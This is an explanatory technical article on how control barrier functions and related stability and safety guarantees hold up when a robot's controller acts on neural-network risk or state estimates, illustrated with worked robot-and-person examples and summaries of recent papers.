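# Stability and safety guarantees for robot controllers that act on learned risk estimates

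## What is a learned-risk controller, and what would a guarantee about it say?

A learned-risk controller is a robot feedback controller whose commands depend on an estimate of danger, which a trained model, usually a neural network, computes from sensor data. Such a controller might slow a delivery robot when a network estimates that a pedestrian is two metres ahead, or turn a drone back when a network rates its path as too risky. Control engineers have long known how to prove that a machine stays within limits or comes to rest where it should, but the classical proofs assume that the controller has access to the machine's state. Here a network supplies part of that information, and its errors are hard to bound. How much of the proof still holds depends on what the network estimates and exactly which property is being proved.

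### The loop

A robot with a learned-risk controller repeats the same loop many times a second. Cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or other sensors record the surroundings, and a trained model turns the recording into a risk estimate. A controller, or a safety filter placed after an ordinary controller, uses the estimate to choose a command. The robot moves, and the sensors record the new scene.

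Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, describe a complete loop of this kind for a wheeled robot in a simulated restaurant. One network outlines the objects in the camera image. The lidar returns inside each outline give the object's position and size and, over successive scans, its velocity. A second network, trained on product photographs and catalogue weights, estimates the object's mass from its image and dimensions. To get the kinetic part of the risk score, the software computes a kinetic energy, ½mv², from the mass and relative speed, divides it by a reference energy and caps the result at 1. Other parts of the score cover objects that could fall, objects that would injure on contact and hot objects. Each part also has a second score for how likely the robot is to meet the hazard on its planned route. The total sets how strongly a mathematical field around the object steers the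 robot away. A waypoint controller that ignores obstacles proposes a velocity, and the filter adjusts it according to the field.

A correct filter strictly enforces the risk estimate it is given, even if that estimate is wrong. Because the controller acts on the estimate, underestimating the danger brings the robot closer to the object, which changes the next image. The model's errors are therefore not independent samples from a fixed test set.

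### Four kinds of estimate

Published systems use quite different quantities as "risk". The simplest is a state or clearance estimate, meaning where the robot is or how many metres separate it from the nearest obstacle. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), the true state x produces a camera image y = p(x), and a learned inverse returns x̂ = x + e(x), with an unknown error e. This kind of estimate has physical units, so someone can find its error by measuring the actual position or distance.

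A collision probability is the model's estimate of the chance that the robot hits something within a given time. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes a probabilistic control framework for a robot among several people. A single probability doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are, so some planners instead use a tail risk, such as the average clearance over the worst 5% of predicted outcomes. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) works with spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages that give worse outcomes more weight. A single run can't confirm or refute any of these estimates. If the model forecasts a 3% chance of collision and the robot passes safely, that is little evidence of whether the forecast was right, so a proper check takes many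 runs.

A learned safety value looks further ahead. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define the exact quantity as

Vₛ(x) = sup over u of min over τ of l(x(τ)),

where l is the signed distance to failure. In words: steer as well as possible from now on, and record the closest approach to failure along the way. Clearance and safety value can disagree. Take a robot that cannot steer, 0.3 m from a wall, which moves towards it at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² at most. It needs 0.5 m to stop, so its clearance is +0.3 m and its safety value is −0.2 m. Computing Vₛ on a grid soon becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, which is why researchers train networks to approximate it. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) concentrates the training data on trajectories along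 the edge of the safe set, where a small error decides whether a state counts as safe, and applies the result as a filter for human-driven vehicles at the limits of handling.

The loosest kind is a semantic hazard score, which rates what an object is or what it may do. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) to decide whether a robot arm should refuse a task. If the task can go ahead, the model names pairs of objects that must not come into certain relative positions, and software turns these pairs into risk fields that correct the arm's motion. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to predict that a fixture will fall or a support will give way, and converts the prediction into a region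 that the object may occupy. In simulation, a four-legged robot using this method stayed safe in 99.3% of episodes, against 43.3% with a filter that used only the current geometry of the obstacles. The test scenes centred on falls, lost supports and knock-on contacts, so the gap measures how much prediction helps when such events occur, but not how often they occur in an ordinary building.

The conversion step in that work matters for proofs because the error in a predicted position can be measured in centimetres, while a risk score, such as a thermal risk of 0.7 for a soup bowl, can't be checked against any measurement.

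### Safe sets and barrier functions

The state x lists what one needs to know about the robot and its surroundings to predict their motion, such as positions and velocities. The input u is what the controller chooses. Most of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics,

x' = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x' is the rate of change of x, f(x) is the drift (the motion under zero input) and g(x) describes how each input acts on the state. The input enters linearly, and this later keeps the computation cheap.

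A designer chooses a function h and counts the states with h(x) ≥ 0 as safe. This safe set is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. Checking that directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories. A control barrier function, or CBF, replaces the task with a condition on each state separately: at every x in the safe set, some available input must achieve

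h'(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The terms L_f h and L_g h are the gradient of h multiplied by f and by g, which give the rates at which drift and input change h. The function α is increasing with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(h) = γh with a decay rate γ > 0. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all on the edge, where h = 0. With α(h) = γh, it implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at or above zero. The theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the edge of the set and that the controller be locally Lipschitz, which rules out abrupt jumps in its output between nearby states.

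A safety filter uses the condition as a constraint. Given a nominal command u_nom from some other controller, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The cost is quadratic and the constraint linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every control cycle. If u has no limits, the solution has a closed form, which Wang and colleagues give as u = u_nom + λ(L_g h)ᵀ. Here λ = max(0, −a/b), a is the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the constraint (negative if it violates it), and b = ‖L_g h‖². This leaves the nominal command unchanged if it already satisfies the constraint and otherwise changes it just enough to satisfy it. When b = 0, the input has no effect on h and λ is zero.

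All of this requires a valid h, and finding one is the hard part. Distance to the wall is not a valid CBF for the robot above that needs half a metre to stop, because in some states with positive distance no input can prevent a collision. A related problem arises when the motors command acceleration and h depends only on position. The first derivative of h then does not contain u, so the filter cannot change it through u. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) handles this with conditions on higher derivatives of h.

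### An illustration: the robot and the person

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot drives straight towards a person who stands still. Let d be the distance between them in metres and v the approach speed, which the controller sets directly, so that d' = −v. The robot must stay 0.5 m away. Take h = d − 0.5 and a decay rate of γ = 1 per second. Since h' = −v, the barrier condition −v ≥ −h becomes

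v ≤ h.

The filter allows an approach speed of up to 1.5 m/s at 2 m from the person, 0.5 m/s at 1 m, and 0 m/s at 0.5 m. In closed form, the filtered speed is the smaller of v_nom and h.

Suppose the nominal command is a constant 1 m/s and the robot starts 3 m from the person. For the first 1.5 seconds the filter changes nothing. At 1.5 m from the person, h equals 1 and the filter starts to limit the speed. From then on v = h, so h' = −h and h = e^(−t), where t is the time since the limiting began. At t = 1 second the robot is 0.87 m from the person and moves at 0.37 m/s. At t = 3 seconds it is at 0.55 m and moves at 0.05 m/s. It keeps approaching the 0.5 m line but never crosses it. The braking is also gentle, because the deceleration is numerically equal to the speed and so never exceeds 1 m/s².

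If something pushes the robot to 0.4 m, the same inequality requires v ≤ −0.1, so the robot backs away, provided it can reverse. Ames and colleagues prove more generally that a controller that meets the condition outside the safe set as well as inside drives the state back towards the set.

The decay rate γ changes how the robot approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With γ = 2, the robot would hold 1 m/s until it was 1 m from the person. Letting a semantic score adjust γ is therefore fairly harmless. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust how conservative a barrier function is, and its robot left 0.405 m more room for a human than for a benign object in the same position. The model takes 0.158 seconds on average to answer, while the controller issues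 a command every 0.0167 seconds, so answers arrive about nine commands late. In the example here, even stale or nonsensical answers could not break the 0.5 m limit as long as they changed only γ and kept it positive and bounded, but this protection does not extend to a score that enters h itself.

The calculation also assumed that the person stood still, that the motors reached a new speed instantly, and that d was known exactly. If the person walked towards the robot at 1 m/s, a robot 0.5 m away would have to reverse at 1 m/s to keep that distance.

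### Safe is not the same as stable

Avoiding collisions does not guarantee that a robot reaches its goal. A Lyapunov function V, a kind of generalised energy, can be used to prove that it does. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) requires V to be zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and never increasing along trajectories. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the goal, the system is asymptotically stable, which means that a robot that starts near the goal stays near it and eventually settles there.

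Stability and safety do not imply each other, even in one dimension. Consider a robot x = 3 m from its charging dock, with an open stairwell between 1 m and 1.5 m from the dock. The rule x' = −x is stable because the function V = x² has the derivative −2x², so the solution converges to the dock. It is also unsafe, because it takes the robot over the edge of the stairwell after 0.69 seconds. Under the opposite rule, x' = x, the robot is safe because h = x − 1.5, its distance from the stairwell, always grows on the robot's side. But this system is unstable, since the robot drives away from the dock forever.

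Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, put both requirements into one quadratic program and rank them. The barrier condition is a hard constraint, and the Lyapunov condition is a soft one that the program may violate by a penalized amount δ. The ranking is necessary in their cruise control example because a driver may set a speed higher than that of the car in front, and keeping a safe following distance must then take priority. Dawson and colleagues point out that this ranking can cause deadlock, in which the robot waits because no safe direction leads closer to the goal. The robot in the illustration would do this if its goal lay behind the person.

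### From certificates on paper to trained ones

In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo showed when a set is invariant. If h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the edge of the set, the set is invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every point of that edge. In the 2000s verification researchers, including Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie, introduced barrier certificates, which prove that a finished system never reaches an unsafe region but do not help to choose its commands. Early versions for systems with inputs required h' ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which is far stricter than safety requires. In the illustration, this condition would forbid the robot to approach the person at all. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues relaxed the condition to h' ≥ −α(h), proved that under mild assumptions this is also necessary for invariance, and made it a constraint that a robot can enforce as it moves.

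The remaining problem was how to find h. Designing it by hand takes intuition and luck, and optimisation over polynomials works only for polynomial systems and scales poorly. Researchers therefore began to train neural networks as certificates, often together with the controller. Dawson and colleagues report applications ranging from drone flight in turbulence to coordinating more than 1,000 agents. A trained certificate still has to be verified before it can support a guarantee. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), who use learned safe sets to control a robot arm in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, warn that the classical guarantee holds only if the computed set is exactly control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some input keeps the robot inside it.

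### Three forms of guarantee

"Provably safe" can stand for promises of very different strength.

| Form | What it covers | For how long | What it assumes about model and estimate | For the robot and the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Every start in the safe set and every disturbance and estimation error within stated bounds | All time, or a stated horizon | The robot model is right up to a bounded disturbance; the estimate's error never exceeds its bound | d never falls below 0.5 m |
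| Probabilistic | At least a stated share of runs from a stated distribution | Usually a stated horizon, such as one approach | The noise follows a known law, or deployment resembles the calibration data | In at least 99% of approaches, d stays at 0.5 m or more throughout |
| Long-run average | The sequence of events that actually occurs | Only in the limit of many decisions | Very little about either; the controller must find out its errors afterwards and have a cautious setting that works | The share of decisions that end inside 0.5 m tends to 1% or less |

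The exact-sensing result for the robot and the person is a worst-case guarantee with all the bounds set to zero. *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025) notes that standard CBF results assume that the safety requirement is compatible with the dynamics and that both the model and the state are perfectly known. These assumptions rarely hold in practice. Dean and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfectly known state and assume instead that the estimation error stays within a known bound for every image the camera can produce from the safe set. Their proof then covers all errors within that bound, including adversarial ones. For a neural network, such a bound is a strong assumption. Worst-case methods also tend to make robots overly cautious, as Cosner notes, and they do not apply when a disturbance has no upper limit, as with Gaussian noise.

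A probabilistic guarantee allows rare large errors, so it has a failure rate, and the time span that rate covers matters. If a filter is right with probability 99% at each step, runs ten steps a second, and makes independent errors, its chance of going a minute without an error is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their position predictions by calibrating the errors jointly across the specified objects, observation times and future times, so that one probability covers the whole set. That probability still describes runs that resemble the calibration data, and it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular run, such as one in which a child steps out from behind a door.

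Long-run average guarantees give up the distribution altogether. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) a single dial λ sets how boldly the agent acts, and the agent learns only after each decision what the loss was. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the method with barrier functions and gives the update as

λ_(k+1) = λ_k + η(ε − l_k),

where l_k is the loss at step k, ε the target and η a step size. A loss above the target makes the robot more cautious, and a loss below it makes the robot bolder. If a sufficiently cautious setting keeps the average loss at or below ε over some fixed number of steps, the long-run average loss is at most ε plus a term that goes to zero, whatever the data and however poor the predictor. With ε = 1%, ten thousand decisions may still include about a hundred errors, and the bound on the average does not prevent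 several of them from falling on the same person. The update also learns from its losses, so a designer would do better to count an intrusion into a generous buffer as a loss than to wait for collisions.

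## Does a barrier function still protect the robot when the risk estimate is wrong?

In the earlier example, the robot drives towards a standing person and must stay 0.5 m away. Suppose the controller no longer has the true distance d, only a network's estimate d̂ from a camera image, which may be up to 0.2 m too large or too small. The filter now enforces v ≤ d̂ − 0.5. If the estimate is always 0.2 m too large, this amounts to v ≤ d − 0.3, and the robot can approach to 0.3 m from the person. This happens without any malfunction in the filter, because the barrier condition holds at every moment for the estimated distance.

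The simplest repair is to subtract the largest possible error and enforce v ≤ d̂ − 0.7. Because d̂ never exceeds d + 0.2, the speed then satisfies v ≤ d − 0.5, and the limit holds again for every error within the bound. The robot pays for this whenever the estimate is better than the worst case. If the error stays constant, the robot approaches these distances:

| Speed limit in the filter | Estimate 0.2 m too large | Estimate exact | Estimate 0.2 m too small |
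|---|---|---|---|
| v ≤ d̂ − 0.5 | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| v ≤ d̂ − 0.7 | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0.9 m |

The extra distance hardly matters in an open hall, but it can keep the robot from getting past in a corridor. Much of the work on robust barrier functions is about computing this margin for more complex dynamics and then reducing it.

### How far a bounded error can push the robot

The unmodified filter still kept a set invariant, only a larger one: the states with d ≥ 0.3. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, turned this observation into a general definition. They consider a controller that intends to apply k(x) while the machine actually receives k(x) + w, where the disturbance w never exceeds a size w̄. The safe set is input-to-state safe if the slightly larger set

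h(x) ≥ −κ(w̄)

is forward invariant, where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The smaller the disturbance, the smaller the violation. Their motive was practical. In earlier lane-keeping work, small sensing errors had carried vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes, and delays had caused collisions between flying robots. Engineers usually added a buffer, but they had no way to calculate how large it should be.

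If α(h) = γh and the disturbance lowers h' by at most ι, then h' ≥ −γh − ι. This bound is zero at h = −ι/γ, so h cannot fall any further. If the robot's wheels may turn 0.2 m/s faster than commanded, a decay rate of γ = 1 lets it come 0.2 m too close, and γ = 2 only 0.1 m. A higher decay rate doesn't help against an error in the distance, because the filter multiplies that error by γ when it computes the speed limit. This cancels the γ in the denominator of ι/γ, and the robot still ends up at 0.3 m.

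A controller that is safe without disturbances may not tolerate them. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x' = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. Zero input is safe because x then decays on its own. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input, x grows without bound from a start at x = 2. They therefore add L_g h, which is −x² in this example, to the command. This term is largest in magnitude in the states where the input, and therefore any disturbance to it, has the most influence on h. With this term, x never exceeds 2 + w̄²/4, which is 2.25 for the disturbance of 1.

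### Tightening the condition

A designer who needs the original limit, and not an enlarged one, has to demand more of each command. Suppose that the real motion is x' = f(x) + g(x)u + w, where the model error w has a length of at most r. The rate of change of h then contains the extra term ∇h·w. In the worst case w points straight against the gradient and this term equals −‖∇h‖r. The robust condition subtracts it in advance:

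L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − ‖∇h(x)‖r ≥ −α(h(x)).

Any command that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the ordinary barrier condition for the real motion, whatever w turns out to be. In the running example, the gradient has length 1 and w could be the person's walking. If the person may approach at up to 0.3 m/s, the filter enforces v ≤ h − 0.3. The robot then stops 0.8 m from someone who stands still. If the person walks towards it, the robot is backing away at 0.3 m/s by the time they are 0.5 m apart.

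A fixed r makes the robot allow for the worst disturbance at all times. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (Das, Wei and Burdick, 2023) instead estimates the disturbance while the robot runs, proves an upper bound on the estimation error, and uses that bound in the constraint. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) brings many such modifications into one form, with input-to-state safety as a special case.

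Neither the walking person nor the slipping wheel is quite the problem of a learned risk estimate, where the controller has a wrong idea of the state itself. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, reduce this problem to the earlier one. A wrong estimate x̂ makes the controller issue k(x̂) in place of k(x). If the command changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, an estimation error of δ acts like an input disturbance of at most Lδ. One version of their condition is

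L_f h + L_g h u − c₁‖L_g h‖ − c₂‖L_g h‖² ≥ −α(h),

with two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The linear term keeps the original set invariant as long as Lδ ≤ c₁. The quadratic term takes over for larger errors and lets the set grow gradually, to h ≥ −(Lδ − c₁)²/(4c₂γ) when α(h) = γh. Input-to-state safe barrier functions have only the quadratic term, so in general they guarantee only an enlarged set. Some other methods have only the linear one, and their guarantee stops abruptly at the threshold.

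With c₁ = c₂ = 0.1, the filter in the running example is again v ≤ d̂ − 0.7. If the error is 0.3 m, the formula gives an enlargement of 0.1 m, so the robot may come as close as 0.4 m but no closer. The designer can build this filter without knowing δ, which is convenient when a neural network's error isn't known in advance. But working out what the filter guarantees still requires δ, which is hard to find. The constant L also matters a good deal, because a controller that reacts sharply to small changes in the state amplifies every error in the estimate.

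### The measurement-robust barrier function

Dean and colleagues had earlier put the estimation error into the barrier condition directly. Their filter evaluates three quantities at the estimate x̂ when it should evaluate them at the true state: L_f h, L_g h and α(h). Each can be wrong by at most its Lipschitz constant (its steepest rate of change) times the error bound ε. Subtracting all the worst cases gives the measurement-robust condition

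L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)),

where K_f, K_α and K_g are the constants for L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. The bound ε may differ from image to image. For the straight approach to the person, K_f and K_g are zero and K_α is 1, so the margin is 0.2 m/s and the filter is once more v ≤ d̂ − 0.7.

The term with ‖u‖ appears once the robot can move freely on the floor. L_g h is then the unit vector that points away from the person, and its direction changes faster the closer the robot is to the person. Outside the 0.5 m circle, K_g is 2 per metre. With ε = 0.2 m, each metre per second of speed therefore reduces the margin by 0.4 m/s, whichever way the robot drives, because the direction away from the person is uncertain.

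Dean and colleagues also use the condition to calculate how much error it tolerates. In this example, their formula allows any error below 0.25 m at the edge of the safe set, and below 0.5 m when the robot is 1.5 m from the person. An error of 0.2 m satisfies the condition everywhere. An error of 0.5 m could not satisfy it when the robot is 0.5 m from the person, because the person might then be on any side of the robot.

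Because the length of u appears in the constraint, the filter becomes a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program. The problem is still convex, and a computer can solve it while the robot moves. Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing machine whose pitch angle and pitch rate had to stay within limits. In one test they shifted the pitch reading by a constant 0.2. In another, a regression model trained on 800 labelled images from a virtual camera estimated position and pitch. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust filter.

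The camera test supports the method, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The largest estimation error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for. The Lipschitz constants came from the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points, which can underestimate the true constant but never overestimate it. The program in the theorem also differs from the one engineers tend to run. The theorem needs a controller whose output doesn't jump. Dean and colleagues leave open whether the exact program has this property, but prove it for a version with a slack variable, which can violate the safety constraint at a penalty.

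Training usually minimises the average error over many images, so it doesn't readily provide the error bound that the proof needs. Dean and colleagues link the bound to the density of the training data and recommend collecting more images from states where the barrier condition tolerates little error. Other researchers certify a bound for the trained network or calibrate one on held-out runs, and each of these methods has its own conditions.

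### When one measurement does not determine the state

The measurement-robust theorem also assumes that some function q recovers the state exactly from the measurement, q(p(x)) = x, so the network only has to approximate a mapping that exists. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed camera that watches a Segway's tilt, but it often fails for a mobile robot among people.

If a pillar hides a person from the camera, the image is the same as it would be if nobody were there. No function of that image can be right in both cases, and more training data won't change this. If the network reports the nearest person at 5 m while somebody stands 1 m away behind the pillar, the error is 4 m. An error bound that covers this case makes the robot treat every hidden area as occupied. That is sometimes the right policy, but the margin then depends on the room's layout and very little on the network's accuracy.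 Velocity is a similar problem because a single image doesn't show how fast someone is walking.

Dean and colleagues leave estimators that combine measurements over time, such as Kalman filters, to future work. The approach of Nanayakkara and colleagues already allows any estimator, because it assumes nothing about where the estimate comes from. However, calculating how far the safe set grows still requires a bound on the distance between the estimate and the truth, and a person the robot has never seen can't be treated as a small error in the estimate.

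### When the margin leaves no admissible command

As the condition gets tighter, fewer commands satisfy it, and eventually none do. Dean and colleagues note that a barrier function that is valid with exact sensing may no longer be valid under their condition. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that their own condition avoids this problem, but only for a robot with unlimited inputs.

Suppose the robot in the running example cannot reverse. The person is 0.8 m away but the estimate d̂ is 0.6 m, so the constraint v ≤ d̂ − 0.7 requires a velocity of −0.1 m/s or less. The filter's optimization problem has no solution, although the robot could stand still and be safe. The theorem does not cover what the software does then (add slack, repeat the last command, stop), so somebody has to decide that separately.

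The situation is worse if the person may walk at 1 m/s and the robot can reverse at only 0.5 m/s. The two margins add up, and the condition becomes v ≤ d̂ − 1.7, which the robot can satisfy only while the estimate is at least 1.2 m. It can't guarantee staying in that region, because the person can close the gap by half a metre every second even when the robot reverses at full speed. This would happen even with perfect sensing, because h = d − 0.5 is not a valid barrier function for this robot and this person.

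One way to ensure that a command exists is to build the safe set around a manoeuvre the robot can certainly perform. In the backup-set method, a state counts as safe if a fixed backup controller, such as one that brakes, can take the robot from there to a known safe region without leaving the permitted states. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) combines this method with the measurement-robust condition. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses input-to-state safety with limited inputs.

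Another approach is to shrink the margin where the robot can see well. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis, considers a robot that gets stuck in front of a gap it could physically pass. Two changes keep the measurement-robust structure intact. The perception module reports an error bound for the current position instead of the global maximum, and the filter uses Lipschitz constants for the grid cells the robot can reach in two steps instead of constants for the whole workspace. A supervisor goes further when the robot stops making progress close to an obstacle. It discards the steepest of the sampled slopes and lowers the speed limit at the same time.

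In a simulated passage, the fixed margin required 0.97 m of free space beyond the square robot's diagonal of 1.41 m. The local error bound reduced this to 0.45 m, and the full method reduced it to 0.34 m. The robot reached the goal only with the full method, and had no collisions. This benefit depended heavily on the quality of the estimator. With the full method, the robot reached the goal when the maximum noise level was 0.1 m, but got stuck at 0.15 m and 0.2 m.

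The worst-case proof applies only while the filter keeps all the slopes, and the supervisor discards some in the narrow gap, where the robot is nearest to the obstacles. The error can also exceed its assumed bound. The bound is three standard deviations of a Gaussian error, which a single coordinate exceeds about 0.3% of the time, or roughly once every seven seconds at the simulation's 50 estimates a second if the errors are independent. A brief excursion need not cause a collision, and no collisions occurred in these runs, but that is experimental evidence rather than a proof. Cosner concedes more generally that using machine learning to choose the degree of robustness may sacrifice the formal guarantee.

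*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) adapts the margin on a real tracked robot outdoors. The robot locates itself by combining camera images with inertial sensor readings, so its position error grows between GPS corrections. At each step, the software samples states from the region where the robot might be, computes the filtered command for each, and chooses the constants c₁ and c₂ that would enlarge the safe set least. The paper reports better performance than with fixed constants. But the theorem requires the largest change in the command over the whole region, which a finite sample may miss.

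### When the score moves the boundary

So far the estimate has told the robot where it is relative to a fixed limit. A semantic score can do something more disruptive, which is to change the limit. Let ρ be the score and D(ρ) the distance that the robot must keep, larger for a person with a pot of boiling soup than for one with a newspaper. The barrier function is h = d − D(ρ). Its rate of change now has two parts,

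h' = −v − D'(ρ)ρ',

and the barrier condition becomes

v ≤ γh − D'(ρ)ρ'.

D'(ρ)ρ' is the speed at which the boundary moves towards the robot. The robot has to give way to the boundary as it would to a walking person.

Suppose the robot stands 1.0 m from the person and the required distance jumps from 0.5 m to 1.5 m because the network has just recognised the pot. The jump changes h from 0.5 to −0.5, which puts the robot outside the safe set. No command could have prevented this, because the change was instantaneous. The barrier condition can now only drive the robot back toward the safe set. It requires v ≤ −0.5, and a robot that can reverse at 0.5 m/s needs at least one second to get clear.

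For a boundary that moves continuously there is a definite speed limit. At the edge h is zero, so the condition reads v ≤ −D'(ρ)ρ'. The lowest available speed is −0.5 m/s, and a solution therefore exists only if

D'(ρ)ρ' ≤ 0.5 m/s.

Further inside the safe set, the boundary may move faster, at up to 0.5 + γh m/s. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.3 m/s, only 0.2 m/s remains at the edge for changes in the score. If the person stands still and the robot starts at the edge, the required distance must take at least two seconds to grow from 0.5 m to 1.5 m. A two-second ramp also works if the robot starts at 1.0 m with γ = 1. The robot backs away as the boundary advances and is at about 1.57 m when the required distance reaches 1.5 m.

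Noise can break this limit even when the score is roughly right. If D(ρ) = 0.5 + ρ in metres, a score that fluctuates by 0.1 between frames at ten frames a second moves the boundary at 1 m/s, twice as fast as the robot can follow. A designer could smooth the score or cap its rate of increase. The invariance proof would then hold, but only for the smoothed distance. While that distance is still increasing, the soup is just as hot, and the robot is closer to it than the designer wanted.

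It is safer for the robot to start with a required distance of 1.5 m for everyone and come closer once it has good evidence that the person carries nothing dangerous. Reducing the required distance only increases h, so it can drop suddenly, whereas increasing it lowers h. Reducing the distance by mistake is still dangerous, and correcting the mistake later means increasing the distance again. This policy would also keep the robot waiting much of the time in a crowded restaurant.

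### A four-factor score in a Poisson safety function

The restaurant robot of Zheng and colleagues largely avoids the moving boundary, because their score sets something else. Their method, Continuous Risk Assessment, combines its four risk factors for an object, written here as r₁ to r₄, into the total

φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄).

A factor without usable evidence gets a default of 0.25. An object with all four factors unknown would therefore score 0.68, which counts as fairly high risk.

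The safety function h is the solution of Poisson's equation in the free space around the robot. It is zero on the surfaces of obstacles and positive between them. A second field G points away from the obstacles, and the score sets its strength at each surface to 0.5 + 1.2φ. The theoretical condition is

G(y)·u ≥ −γh(y),

where y is the robot's position and u its velocity. At a surface h is zero and G is parallel to the gradient of h, so the condition forbids any motion into the obstacle. This holds for every strength above zero. Since φ always lies between 0 and 1, even a completely wrong score leaves the strength between 0.5 and 1.7, and under the theorem's assumptions the robot still doesn't hit anything.

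By the same argument, a correct score adds nothing to the guarantee. A higher score makes the robot turn away more strongly, but the zero level of h stays on the object's surface whether the object is a cushion or a knife, so the invariance condition doesn't guarantee any more clearance. Zheng and colleagues prove no theorem about error in the score, and they hardly need one for collision avoidance alone. A claim such as "the robot stays a metre away from hot objects" would need one, and that theorem would have to account for the boundary motion described above. Their test with a shallow hole in the floor comes closer to that case, because the software itself marks the hole as a region to avoid, and there is no barrier if it fails to recognise the hole.

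The theorem also covers a simpler case than the simulated system. It assumes that the robot is a point that can move in any direction at the commanded velocity, and that obstacle positions are known exactly. The simulated robot has two driven wheels and can't move sideways, so the software applies its filter to a point ahead of the robot. For moving scenes, the software adds the rate at which h changes over time, multiplied by an adjustable factor. Unless that factor is 1, the constraint doesn't give obstacle motion its full weight.

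In the reported results, the risk score changes much more with an object's sharpness than with the robot's speed. On photographs of 50 sharp and 50 rounded or blunt objects, with the other factors held fixed, the mean score was 0.709 for the sharp objects and 0.576 for the rest. Under the field's formula, this difference makes the push about 13% stronger. When the robot drove past one stationary obstacle with its speed set to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m/s, the mean score was 0.4489, 0.4522 and 0.4630. The robot's kinetic energy is sixteen times higher at 0.8 m/s than at 0.2 m/s, but the field grows by less than 2%. Zheng and colleagues observed larger detours at higher speeds, but a change this small may not be the main cause, since a faster robot would probably swing wider anyway. They tested navigation only in simulation, and none of these results compares the score with actual harm.

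### Contextual rules that do move the boundary

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, use a vision-language model to determine where the robot may go. Their system, CORE, gives the model a camera image and gets back rules such as "on the floor" for permitted areas and "around the wet-floor sign" for forbidden ones. A segmentation network finds the things named in the rules, and depth data place them on a map with 0.2 m cells. For each cell, the system counts the safe and unsafe observations. The barrier function is the distance to the edge of the region where at least half the observations were safe. A new answer from the model can therefore move the boundary, as in the example of the pot.

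The invariance argument excludes sudden changes. Ravichandran and colleagues assume that, while the robot is inside the safe set, an update never makes its current position unsafe, so the system must recognise a forbidden area before the robot enters it. They then analyse how likely this is, going well beyond Zheng and colleagues. They also distinguish this problem from the one that measurement-robust barrier functions solve, because no error radius around the robot's position accounts for a sign that the model fails to detect.

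The analysis starts from a function m(r), a cautious lower estimate of the probability that one look reveals an unsafe area at distance r. After k looks without a detection, the chance that the system has missed such an area is (1 − m(r))^k. Let r now be the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe area. The quantity 1/(r + ℓ), where ℓ is a positive constant, grows as the robot approaches the area and reaches 1/ℓ when the robot enters it. The robot must take enough looks to keep the expected value of this quantity below a small fraction of 1/ℓ. By Ville's inequality, if a nonnegative random quantity is never expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/a times its starting value is at most a. The fraction therefore bounds the probability of ever entering an undetected unsafe area. Ravichandran and colleagues add a separate allowance for scenes in which the model can't recognise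 the hazard at all.

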